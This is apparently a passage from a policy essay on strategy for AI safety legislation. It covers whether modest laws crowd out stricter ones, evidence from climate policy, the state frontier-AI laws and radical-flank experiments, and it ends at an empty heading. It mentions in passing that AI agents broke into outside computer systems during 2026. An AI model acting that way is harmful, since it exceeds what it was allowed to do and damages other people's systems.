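| Carbon tax described as costly, with an unrelated savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, decisions in a different order | 61% | 43% |
| Social Security expansion, decisions in a different order | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Social Security expansion, the same graduates | 64% | 54% |

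The unrelated nudge made no difference to support for the tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies. Asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge either. Hagmann and his colleagues concluded that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Participants generally thought the nudge would work at least as well as the tax, although economists would expect the tax to achieve far more.

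The size of the effect varied. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with about 400 new people, support fell by only about eight percentage points, too little to rule out chance. Support fell by about as much among another 400 who read a description stressing the tax's costs, and the researchers did find an effect when they analyzed both groups together. The ten-point fall among the graduates asked about Social Security narrowly missed the usual standard for ruling out chance.

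The participants made hypothetical decisions in a few minutes and never lived under the nudge, so the experiments could not detect a ratchet that works through new offices or companies' investments. They do show that crowding out can start as soon as people hear about an easier option, before anyone adopts it.

The last experiment also tested a remedy. Support for the tax was 60% among people who had considered the nudge first and 72% among those who also learned how little the nudge would do. Support for the nudge was almost the same in both groups. An advocate for a transparency law could therefore say what it leaves undone without losing much support for it. The politicians who sign such a law have an incentive to play down what it leaves undone, since they want credit for solving the problem.

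### When a better status quo gets in the way

In the agenda-setter model, a law already in force reduces what the same legislator will accept next. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) adds an election between the first vote and the second, so the person proposing the first law does not know who will write the next bill or whose vote will decide it.

Suppose today's rules have a strictness of 0, and negative numbers mean weaker rules. The legislator who decides will accept any policy at least as close to her ideal point as the law already in force, so if her ideal point is 2, she would accept a law with a strictness of 4. After the election, the next sponsor might want a very strict law or a very weak one, and the deciding legislator's ideal point might be 5 or −1.

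| After the election | Final policy if nothing passes today | Final policy if a law at 4 passes today |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor and the legislator both want stricter rules | 10 | 6 |
| The sponsor and the legislator both want weaker rules | −2 | −6 |
| They want to move in opposite directions | 0 | 4 |

In the first row, a legislator at 5 would accept a law at 10 if there were no law, but nothing above 6 if there were already a law at 4. In the second row, a legislator at −1 dislikes the law at 4 so much that she would accept a law at −6 to replace it. In the third row, neither side can change anything, so whatever passed today stays in force.

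Passing the law today therefore makes the later policy four steps worse for the advocate if the sponsor and legislator agree, whichever way they lean, and four steps better if they are deadlocked. It also makes policy four steps stricter until the election. If the years after the election matter three times as much as the years before, and every step matters equally, the advocate should pass the law today unless the chance of agreement is above two-thirds. Buisseret and Bernhardt instead assume that each further step away from what the proposer wants hurts more than the last, which gives the second row more weight.

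Deadlock is common in Washington, so under the model it is usually better to accept a small federal law when one is available. Waiting makes more sense in a state where the advocate expects a supportive governor and legislative majority after the next election.

The model leaves out the ratchet because it assumes that the first law does not change what anyone wants. If living under the law at 4 moved the legislator's ideal point from 5 to 7, she would again accept a law at 10. In general, the first law will make the later law weaker unless it moves her ideal point by at least half its own strictness.

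Opponents of regulation can exploit the same effect by offering a small reform early. In 1867 a Conservative government in Britain gave the vote to many working-class men. One historian cited by Buisseret and Bernhardt thought this delayed further reform for nearly 20 years. An AI company that fears licensing might support a transparency law to delay it.

Holding out for more can fail as well. In 1969 left-wing Labour members of parliament who wanted to abolish the House of Lords helped defeat a plan to weaken it, because they feared a reformed chamber would last longer. The Lords still exists, and most hereditary members kept their seats until 1999. In 2009 TheClean.org, a coalition of American renewable energy campaigners, opposed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, partly because it feared the public might think the problem was solved. The bill failed in the Senate, mostly for other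 reasons, and Congress has never passed a national cap.

### Evidence from climate policy

Governments have been adopting climate laws for much longer than AI laws, so there is more evidence about what happens after a modest first law. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, used Germany and California to illustrate how governments can deliberately tighten policy in steps. Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018) explains that governments do this by identifying the obstacles to a stricter policy and choosing a policy now that will remove them.

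At first, the main obstacle to climate policy is that established companies oppose it and nobody powerful supports it. Early policies should therefore build new interest groups and win over some existing ones, according to Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024). Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, found that California and the European Union supported clean energy first, which created businesses with a stake in further action before governments put a price on carbon.

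*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examines the order in which 15 countries that had a national carbon price by 2020 adopted eight types of climate policy, including subsidies, regulations and carbon pricing. Carbon pricing came last in 12 of the 15. The average gap between a country's other policies and its carbon price ranged from about five years in the EU countries to 18 years in Canada. Countries that had used more types of policy in more parts of their economies were more likely to adopt a carbon price and tended to start with a higher one.

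This order is consistent with small laws leading to larger ones, but Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim that the earlier policies caused the later ones. Some countries may be more willing to adopt climate policies of every kind, and a government that already plans a carbon price may introduce subsidies first to prepare for it. Five of the 15 countries adopted their price together through the EU's emissions trading system, so there were only about eleven separate decisions. The sample also leaves out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland, which were among the first to price carbon, because the data on their other policies were incomplete. If any of them started with a carbon tax, that would weaken the case that other climate policies need to come first.

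Many countries also adopted early climate policies without going on to price carbon. At the end of 2020, about 85% of the world's emissions had no explicit carbon price, although several of the largest emitters had already used most other types of policy.

Even if small laws do lead to larger ones, five to 18 years is a long time for someone who expects dangerous AI within five. However, countries that adopted carbon prices more recently had fewer policies in place beforehand. Linsenmeier and colleagues suggest that cheaper technology and the chance to copy other governments may explain this. AI laws could also spread faster once one government has written a workable law for others to copy.

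Surveys of voters give mixed evidence. *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) reported a survey of Swiss voters taken just before a June 2021 referendum on a climate law. Voters who thought earlier policies had worked were more willing to accept higher carbon prices, and this link was particularly clear among conservatives. But people who like climate policy in general may simply have answered both questions favourably. The law was narrowly rejected in the referendum. *Public support for more ambitious climate policies* reported a survey experiment in Germany, where support fell when the proposed policies were more ambitious than existing ones, especially when the descriptions focused on a higher carbon price. The success of earlier policies may reduce opposition to more ambitious ones without making them popular.

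AI transparency laws lack one of the main advantages of early climate policy. Subsidies gave solar companies and their workers a reason to defend the policy and ask for more, but a duty to publish safety plans benefits few people so directly. Mandatory audits could attract more support because auditing firms would earn money from them, though those firms would also have a reason to defend audits that achieved very little.

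### From SB 1047 to SB 315

State laws on frontier AI have become stricter since 2025, but they came after an even stricter bill failed. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, followed much of that advice in SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto.

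New York and Illinois then passed laws with the same basic structure. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the three laws shortly before Illinois's governor signed SB 315.

| Provision | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | Signed in September 2025 | Signed in December 2025 | Law since July 2026 |
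| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | 30% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
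| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | No | No |

Between SB 53 and SB 315, the usual reporting deadline fell from 15 days to three, the highest fine tripled to $3 million, and the audit requirement returned. But none of the three laws lets a state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The fines are also small for the companies involved. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue.

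The defeat of SB 1047 probably helped shape SB 53. Wiener already had a draft, a coalition and a clear idea of what Newsom would not sign, and the governor would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on his own experts' advice. It is harder to tell whether the defeat made a transparency law more likely. By 2025 several leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring them meant little extra work for those companies. SB 53 would have had that advantage even without SB 1047. Without the fight over the stricter bill, California might even have passed a transparency law a year earlier.

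The veto of SB 1047 also meant losing audits that would have started in 2026, two years before Illinois's. Some campaigners for a pause concluded from the veto that the companies would block any useful rule, however moderate. The three later laws show that some binding rules can pass, but they won't persuade a campaigner who thinks only the shutdown requirement and the ban on release mattered.

New York's experience looks more like a small law crowding out a larger one. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California adopted SB 53 before Governor Hochul had signed the bill, and she then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum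 fines by 90%, but kept the 72-hour deadline. Companies had lobbied against the stricter version, so she might have weakened it anyway, but SB 53 gave her a milder text to copy.

Illinois went further than California or New York. This is easier to explain if a law in one state can lead to stronger laws in other states as well as in the same state. Illinois still had no frontier AI law when its legislators voted on SB 315, so the obstacle in Buisseret and Bernhardt's model was mostly absent. The legislators could still copy California's and New York's texts, and the companies had already paid for most of what the bill required. Strengthening SB 53 in California would be harder, because legislators there can point to the law they already have.

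The House draft of June 2026 would bring much of this framework into federal law. It would go further than Illinois by requiring licensed auditors to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether it complies with the law. After the first audit, auditors would repeat these checks every six months. But the draft's usual reporting deadline would be 15 days, as in California, instead of 72 hours, and its three-year moratorium on state laws would probably suspend the stricter state deadlines. Virginia also considered licensing auditors, but the bill it enacted in 2026 only ordered a study of the idea.

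### Laws that went backwards

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed its start date, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

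This reversal is closer to the second row of the election example, in which a strict law gives its opponents more to bargain over once they gain power. Crowding out does not explain it, since nobody weakened the law because voters thought it had solved the problem. Colorado ended up with a weaker law rather than none, so an advocate who wanted only a duty to give notice could count the episode as a gain.

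The European Union has also retreated, by postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which started in August 2025, stayed in force.

In both places, the duties that legislators weakened or delayed had not yet taken effect, so officials had never enforced them and nobody had benefited from them. Some companies had spent money preparing, but they could still avoid the yearly cost of complying. Biden's reporting duty had taken effect, but it rested on an executive order. These cases suggest that a ratchet is strongest for duties that a legislature has passed and companies already follow, although three reversals are too few to establish a rule.

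Illinois's audit duty is more exposed. Legislators passed it in 2026, but it does not start until January 2028, so opponents have well over a year to weaken it before the first required audit. Delaying a duty's start makes it easier to pass but can also make it easier to remove. Suppose an audit duty that starts immediately has a 40% chance of passing and a 90% chance of surviving if it passes, while a delayed version has a 50% chance of passing but only a 60% chance of surviving until it starts. The immediate version has a 36% chance of passing and lasting, compared with 30% for the delayed one, so an advocate should not give up the early start date just to win a few more votes.

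## What very strict demands do to the debate

A proposal can affect later policy even if it never becomes law. Advocates who ask for a halt to frontier development often expect Congress to refuse, but hope that asking will make some other law easier to pass. They usually call this moving the *Overton window*, the range of policies that politicians can support without looking unreasonable. Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, argued in the 1990s that politicians rarely step outside this range, so a think tank should try to change what the public finds acceptable.

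People use the phrase for at least four effects, which predict different things.

| Effect | How it works | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring a negotiation | A legislator refuses to support a halt, and the advocate then asks for less | She is more likely to accept the milder law |
| Making moderates look reasonable | A group that demands a halt makes other groups seem moderate | Support rises for the other groups, and perhaps for their bills |
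| Making an idea familiar | People hear about a halt so often that it stops sounding strange | Support for the halt itself rises, probably over years |
| Discrediting | People associate everyone who worries about AI with the demand they find most absurd | Support falls for the halt and for milder laws |

These effects also require different behaviour. To anchor a negotiation, a group has to back down at some point, whereas a group trying to make a halt familiar should keep asking for it. Making moderates look reasonable works best if the moderates are clearly a separate group.

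### Asking for more than you expect to get

In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues stopped students at Arizona State University and asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. About 17% agreed. They first asked other students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. After these students refused, half agreed to the zoo trip. Psychologists call this the *door-in-the-face* technique.

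That experiment had only 72 students, but Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated it in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* and found similar rates of agreement. Starting with the large request worked better than asking only about the zoo or starting with another small request. The researchers approached 410 people on a campus in Cologne, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

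Cialdini thought people treat the smaller request as a concession and feel they owe one in return, which would require the same person to make both requests. His team tested this by having a second person make the smaller request, about the zoo. About 11% agreed, compared with 32% of those who heard the smaller request alone and 56% of those who heard both from one person. Each group had about 20 people, so the exact figures are unreliable. The experiment gives no reason to think that one organisation's demand for a halt makes a legislator feel she owes a concession to another organisation with a transparency bill.

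People may also agree to a request and then not act on it. According to the University at Buffalo, a review of door-in-the-face experiments found that the technique gets people to say yes but is much less successful at getting them to hand over money. A legislator might likewise tell a lobbyist that a reporting duty sounds sensible but not vote for one.

The students were also dealing with a stranger they would probably never see again, whereas legislators meet the same lobbyists for years. If a group always asks for a halt and settles for a report, congressional staff will soon treat the halt as an opening bid. And a group that thinks only a halt will work cannot use it as a bargaining chip without misleading people about what it believes.

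A strict demand can still influence a negotiation if the other side thinks the demand might succeed. Suppose an audit law would cost a company $20 million and a halt would cost it $10 billion. Whether or not it feels obliged to, the company should accept the audit law if doing so lowers the chance of a halt by more than 0.2 percentage points. But people who want a halt may not consider this a success, because the company accepts the law only because it expects the law to make a halt less likely.

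### Making moderates look reasonable

The effect of a movement's radical wing on its moderate wing is called the *radical flank effect*, and it can help or hurt the moderates. It is hard to measure from history, because radicals may become active when the moderates are already making progress. In October 2018, for example, British ministers asked their official advisers about a target for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions. The protest group Extinction Rebellion then launched publicly, and it demanded net zero by 2025. In June 2019, two months after the group blocked roads in central London, Parliament adopted a more moderate target of 2050. Because ministers were considering a target before the group launched, it is hard to tell how much the group influenced the decision.

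*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two online experiments in the United States. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics but kept the description of the moderate group the same.

In the first experiment, with 1,116 people, the other group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. It either marched peacefully or used tactics such as blocking traffic and pouring blood on meat trucks. In the second, with 1,656 people, the other group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. Its members either marched, or damaged property and threw stones at oil company employees' cars.

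| The other group's aims and tactics | Support for the moderate animal group (out of 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. If half the public initially supported the moderates and opinions followed a bell curve, this would raise support to about 56%. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

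Radical aims made almost no difference to support for the moderates. Most campaigns to pause AI combine radical aims with peaceful tactics, as in the second row. In both experiments, support for the moderates was slightly higher in that row than in the first, but with samples of this size the differences could easily be due to chance.

The harm to the group with radical aims was much larger. In the animal experiment, its support was 2.53 out of 7, compared with 4.46 when its aims were moderate. Radical tactics reduced its support by only about half as much. Asking for a ban therefore hurt the group's popularity more than blocking traffic did, and it helped the moderates less. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people outside a movement learn more from what activists do than from what they say they want.

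More support for a moderate group does not necessarily mean more support for its policies. Radical tactics did not change participants' answers to broader questions about animal rights, such as whether they planned to eat less meat. In the climate experiment, the researchers found no drop in support for climate policies but did not report a rise either. An advocate who needs votes for a bill might gain nothing from being better liked.

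These experiments are some evidence that radicals don't discredit moderates, since neither radical aims nor radical tactics lowered support for the moderates. But participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast easier to notice, and nobody tried to convince them that the groups were really the same. Simpson and colleagues expect that opponents who convinced people of this could shrink the effect or reverse it. AI safety groups may be especially vulnerable to this, because many of them share funders.

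Six earlier experiments by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests made people identify less with the cause, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The experiments covered movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The two sets of results are compatible, since people can dislike a movement more because of its radicals and still prefer its moderates to them.

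The effect is harder to predict for legislators, who know the groups better and usually vote on one bill at a time. In the agenda-setter model, a legislator compares a transparency bill with the status quo, so a ban that is not up for a vote does not affect her choice. In practice, a proposed ban might give her political cover, because she could tell voters who fear AI that she acted and tell donors that she rejected the extreme version.

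The contrast can also work in reverse. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* argues that someone can push an idea out of the Overton window by inventing a new moderate position next to it. In its example, explorers are in a cave where rocks have begun to fall. Some want to turn back and others want to go deeper. Then a third group proposes wearing helmets, and turning back starts to look extreme. When a large rock falls, the explorers put on helmets and carry on. The example has no data behind it, but it describes what pause campaigners fear from a transparency law passed just after an incident.

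### How people respond to warnings about AI

Few experiments have tested messages about AI, and most of those compare dangers instead of demands. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that human extinction was the least motivating harm, scoring 14 out of 100. It also says that the largest protest so far by PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, drew only about 300 people in London that February.

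Willingness to act is different from support for a law. Someone who would never go to a march might still want their representative to vote for a ban. A campaigner can also demand a halt while talking mostly about jobs or children, so the trial does not show that the demand itself puts people off.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests a way to bring extreme risks into the argument. The consultancy played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. The story that worked with every group began with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described the Hugging Face breach, and only then turned to future catastrophes. It supported safety guardrails, a much milder demand than a halt. Focus groups are also small and have no control group, so they are better for finding a promising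 message than for measuring its effect.

Moderate proposals may not need much help from a radical flank to win over the public. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely American voters to compare policies for advanced AI two at a time. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, and no regulation lost every comparison. If voters already want binding standards, the main obstacles are Congress and the companies' lobbying.

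Researchers could measure the effect of a strict demand by showing half their participants a proposal to ban superintelligence and then asking everyone about an audit law. They could repeat the experiment with an opponent's message claiming that the same people are behind both proposals. Congressional staff would be the most useful participants, though much harder to recruit than the general public.

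### Whether strict proposals cost credibility

As part of his case for small wins, Levin argued that asking for a radical policy can accidentally narrow the Overton window, the range of policies considered acceptable. He thought the window metaphor misled advocates, because nobody closes a real window by accident while trying to open it. Policymakers have very little time, so they judge proposals partly by whether the people behind them seem credible and whether others agree. An absurd-sounding idea can therefore damage its author, the author's allies and everything else they propose.

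One commenter disagreed, having asked some 20 to 40 policymakers outside the AI safety community what annoyed them about meetings or wasted their time. None complained about ideas being too radical. The closest complaint was about groups that did not understand why something could not happen, for example because it needed a particular committee's approval. Many staff were curious about the more extreme scenarios. The commenter concluded that advocates lose credibility by being rude, badly informed or vague about what they want.

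This is useful evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds. If none of 30 randomly chosen policymakers mentioned radical ideas, up to about 10% of all policymakers could still find such ideas annoying. But these policymakers weren't a random sample. Those who thought the commenter's views absurd may have declined to meet, and those who did meet may have been too polite to say so. A staffer can also enjoy a conversation about rogue AI and still advise her boss to avoid the subject.

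Levin accepted that being radical is different from being badly informed, but answered that a radical proposal takes more explaining. Amending an existing export-control law is a fairly simple request. A new agency to license training runs needs legal powers, a budget and the approval of several committees, so its advocates have many more chances to seem not to understand the process. Green-Lowe thinks a staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year for each proposal. An advocate could explain a reporting duty in that time, but probably not an international treaty and how inspectors would verify compliance.

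Both positions imply that an advocate who wants a halt should meet a legislator knowing which committee would handle it, which law it would amend and what the legislator could do this month. They disagree about whether this preparation is enough. It may not be if colleagues or opponents hear only a one-line summary.

As the commenter pointed out, opponents also have an incentive to call any regulation extreme. Critics called SB 1047 extreme, although it would not have paused AI development. If a moderate bill attracts the same attacks as a ban, avoiding strict demands protects credibility less than Levin hoped. But strict demands still give opponents real statements to quote. An organisation that has publicly supported a pause will find it harder to convince a wary legislator that it wants only incident reporting.

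### The pause letter, the TIME article and the superintelligence statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major laboratory announced a pause in response. About 60% of the public supported the idea, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

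The letter did not stop governments from taking milder steps. In October President Biden signed the order that included Levin's reporting duty, and in November 28 countries signed a declaration in Britain that acknowledged catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Supporters can argue that the letter helped, though ChatGPT had come out only four months before it and governments would probably have become interested in AI anyway. Levin said he wasn't sure whether the letter had done more good than harm.

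The strict demand lost the campaign some potential allies. Many researchers who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination, reacted with outrage, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). Some pointed out that prominent signatories of the 2023 letters ran AI companies and could simply have paused their own work. But the strictness of the demand was not the only cause. A second letter, from the Center for AI Safety, proposed no policy. It was a single sentence comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, yet the computer scientist Joanna Bryson accused it of interfering with regulation.

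A week after the pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in TIME magazine that six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and he wrote that governments should enforce it even if that meant destroying a rogue data centre with an airstrike. The commenter who answered Levin thought the article had done good. Levin was surprised because he regularly heard people in Washington cite "bombing datacenters" as an obviously extreme idea. Sometimes this seemed to make milder ideas look reasonable, but often people used it as evidence that those who worry about AI should be ignored.

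The airstrike was a small part of the article, and Yudkowsky meant it as a way to enforce an international agreement. But a serious ban needs some means of enforcement, and opponents can quote the most alarming one without the reasoning behind it. It is harder to do this with a warning about extinction. Levin thought the Center for AI Safety's letter and the public warnings of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been valuable, and he distinguished them from demands for drastic action.

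The Future of Life Institute returned to strict demands in October 2025 with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, which made it hard to dismiss the demand as belonging to one party or a small group of researchers. The statement avoided the TIME article's problem by leaving out enforcement, but that meant a legislator who agreed with it still had no bill to support.

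Sanders and Casar introduced such a bill eleven months later. That an idea from an open letter reached Congress so quickly fits the view that familiarity makes strict demands more acceptable. But the bill may have had other causes, since AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during those months and Sanders was already one of the industry's strongest critics. One bill that is unlikely to pass is also weak evidence that most politicians could now safely support a ban.

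### The data-centre bill

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had made another strict demand earlier in 2026, their moratorium on building data centres. Leicht argues that the radical flank effect cannot work for this bill because it has no moderate counterpart. Within hours, moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the whole idea, using phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First". A proposal from another Democratic senator, Elissa Slotkin, seemed to Leicht to address entirely different concerns.

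Leicht expects condemning the pause to become an easy way for politicians to show they aren't against technology or growth. He also doubts that the bill's supporters on the left and right can win over the centre. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, expressed sympathy with the bill's concerns, but past ideas that he and Sanders shared, such as a cap on credit card interest, have had little success in Congress. Moderates who borrow from the campaign are likely to take its popular arguments about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk. Leicht thinks this selective borrowing matters less for climate change, where any law that cuts emissions helps.

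Part of this argument could support the other side. A senator who condemns the moratorium while proposing mandatory audits uses the contrast between the two. Simpson and colleagues expect a moderate group to gain more if it distances itself from the radicals. So Warner's reaction is bad news for an advocate of audits only if he and his colleagues never propose anything of their own.

The moderate counterparts that Leicht could not find in the Senate have also appeared in state politics. Governor Hochul's data-centre pause in New York is milder than the legislature's bill, and New Mexico's incoming governor has also promised a pause. Milder versions of the demand can attract mainstream politicians, at least where voters worry about electricity and water. But there is no sign that the federal bill caused either decision, and neither was mainly about catastrophic risk. This supports Leicht's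 prediction that moderates will adopt the popular concerns and leave out the rest.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, is much more hopeful about pausing AI. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she argues that people judge what is acceptable by the culture around them and then forget that they ever thought differently. Most of the adults she knew in 2000 didn't support same-sex marriage, but many of them would now say they always had.

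Elmore says AI safety experts told her three years earlier that a pause was politically impossible, that the public did not care enough about AI, and that extinction was too strange a subject for a mass movement. She reports that Americans now rank AI danger above abortion or guns in importance, and that the former presidential candidate Mitt Romney has called the risk of extinction "our highest and most urgent national priority". She also cites a White House decision to use export controls to cut off access to one of Anthropic's models, and describes that decision as a partial pause.

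Elmore is right that opinion moved quickly, but these examples are weak evidence that demanding a pause caused the change. Romney warned of a danger, and the export controls covered one company's model. Elmore also chose causes that eventually won, such as same-sex marriage and civil rights. Campaigners for equally radical ideas that never caught on could have told the same story halfway through. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States took more than 20 years to rise from about a quarter of the public to about 70%, which would be too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon.

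### The ten-year moratorium on state laws

Opponents of regulation made a maximal demand of their own. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing those laws with federal rules. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected.

The Senate sponsors then used roughly the tactic that had worked in the door-in-the-face experiments. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, agreed with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn to cut it to five years and add exceptions, including one for child safety. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later and proposed removing the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, despite the concessions Cruz had offered.

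The vote makes the opposition look larger than it was. Once defeat was certain, senators had no reason to defend the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to remove it. But the people who had organised against it stayed in contact. Late that year, supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. State officials, child-safety groups, unions and AI safety groups opposed it, and that attempt failed too. Leicht thinks this coalition held together because its members only had to agree on stopping something. He expects them to find it much harder to agree on what a pause should contain.

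The demand seems to have discredited preemption, since later proposals faced opponents who were already organised and suspicious. But the idea may also have become more familiar. Trump's executive order against state AI laws came five months after the vote, and by June 2026 a bipartisan House draft contained a narrower three-year version of preemption. Supporters might have got that far sooner by starting with the narrow version, or they might never have got the subject onto the agenda.

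A campaign for a halt could fail in the same way. The coalition of 2025 was defending the states' existing powers, so it only had to block a change. Companies and their allies would have the same advantage against a halt, along with far more money. If a failed bill led them to build a permanent organisation against AI regulation, it would oppose every later safety bill. That harm is smaller than it would have been in 2023, since the industry already funds political committees to fight regulation.

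### Whether campaigns or events changed opinion

Showing that a strict demand moved the Overton window requires comparing what happened with what would have happened anyway. This is hard to do, as polling on a six-month pause in 2023 illustrates. Pollsters found 60% support soon after the letter appeared, but most people had probably never read the letter, and many respondents were likely to favour a pause as soon as they were asked about it. The letter gave pollsters a reason to ask and campaigners a result to cite, which is useful but different from changing people's minds.

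High-profile warnings over the next two years seem to have done little to increase public interest in AI regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that they had, and argues that talking directly about extinction may not be a workable way to mobilise people. In 2026 politicians became much more willing to discuss strict measures, but data-centre construction, fears about jobs and the summer's break-ins came at around the same time and could also explain the change.

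*Go mobilize*, a case study of earlier campaigns against genetically modified crops written for people who want to pause AI, found that a few trigger events rapidly changed public opinion and were crucial to Europe's stricter rules. Small protests also got far more media coverage than their size would suggest. The campaigners did not cause the events, but they already had an explanation and a demand to offer when the public started paying attention.

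Campaigns may also affect which politicians are ready to act when something happens. PauseAI campaigners say a member of the European Parliament told them she agreed with them but could not act without public support. If many politicians privately feel this way, visible support for a halt could persuade several of them to speak out at the same time. If few do, the campaign would mostly reveal how little support there is.

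An advocate can include this in the expected-value calculation. Suppose a campaign changes nothing in ordinary years, but raises the chance of a halt from 4% to 8% if a policy window opens. If the chance of a window is 25%, the campaign raises the overall chance of a halt by one percentage point. If a halt is worth 100, that gain is worth 1. To cancel it out, the campaign would have to reduce the chance of a transparency law, worth 10, by ten percentage points. If the campaign raised the chance of a halt during a window only from 4% to 4.4%, a one-point drop in the law's chance would cancel out the gain.

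Neither number is known, but an advocate can learn something about both. A group planning a campaign in one state could survey legislators there, and in a similar state with no campaign, on their views of a halt and of a transparency law, then survey the same legislators again after the campaign. The two states would not match perfectly, but comparing how views changed in each would help separate the campaign's effect from that of national news.

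## When to accept a compromise and when to hold out

Sooner or later a legislator will offer an advocate a weaker law than the advocate wanted. Accepting it may use up the chance of a better one, while refusing it may leave the advocate with nothing. Call the value of the law on offer *A*, the value of a better law that might come later *B*, the value of the status quo *S*, and the chance of getting the better law after a refusal *q*. The advocate should accept if

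*A > qB + (1 − q)S*

Suppose the offer is worth 40 (*A*), the better law 70 (*B*) and the status quo 20 (*S*). If holding out wins the better law with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the status quo, its expected value is 20 + 50*q*, which exceeds the offer's 40 if *q* is above 40%. The general threshold is (*A* − *S*)/(*B* − *S*), the share of the possible gain that the offer would deliver, which here is 20 of the 50 points.

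The later law may also come too late. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a disaster happens before the second vote and makes anything Congress does afterward worthless, and that the value of 40 for today's offer already allows for this risk. Holding out then loses 15% of its value, so *q* must exceed 54%. If a late law were instead no better than the status quo, *q* would have to exceed only 47%.

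| Version of the example | Holding out pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| Offer worth 40, better law 70, status quo 20 | 40% |
| The same, with a 15% chance that the second vote comes too late | 54% |
| Status quo worth 30 instead of 20 | 25% |
| Accepting the offer still leaves a 20% chance of reaching 70 | 52% |
| The offer stays open after a refusal, with a 15% chance that the second vote comes too late | 24% |

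Accepting a compromise is more attractive if it can later be strengthened into the better law, and less attractive if it would block that law. If legislators would still pass the compromise after the better law failed, an advocate who holds out risks only a delay.

### Estimating the numbers

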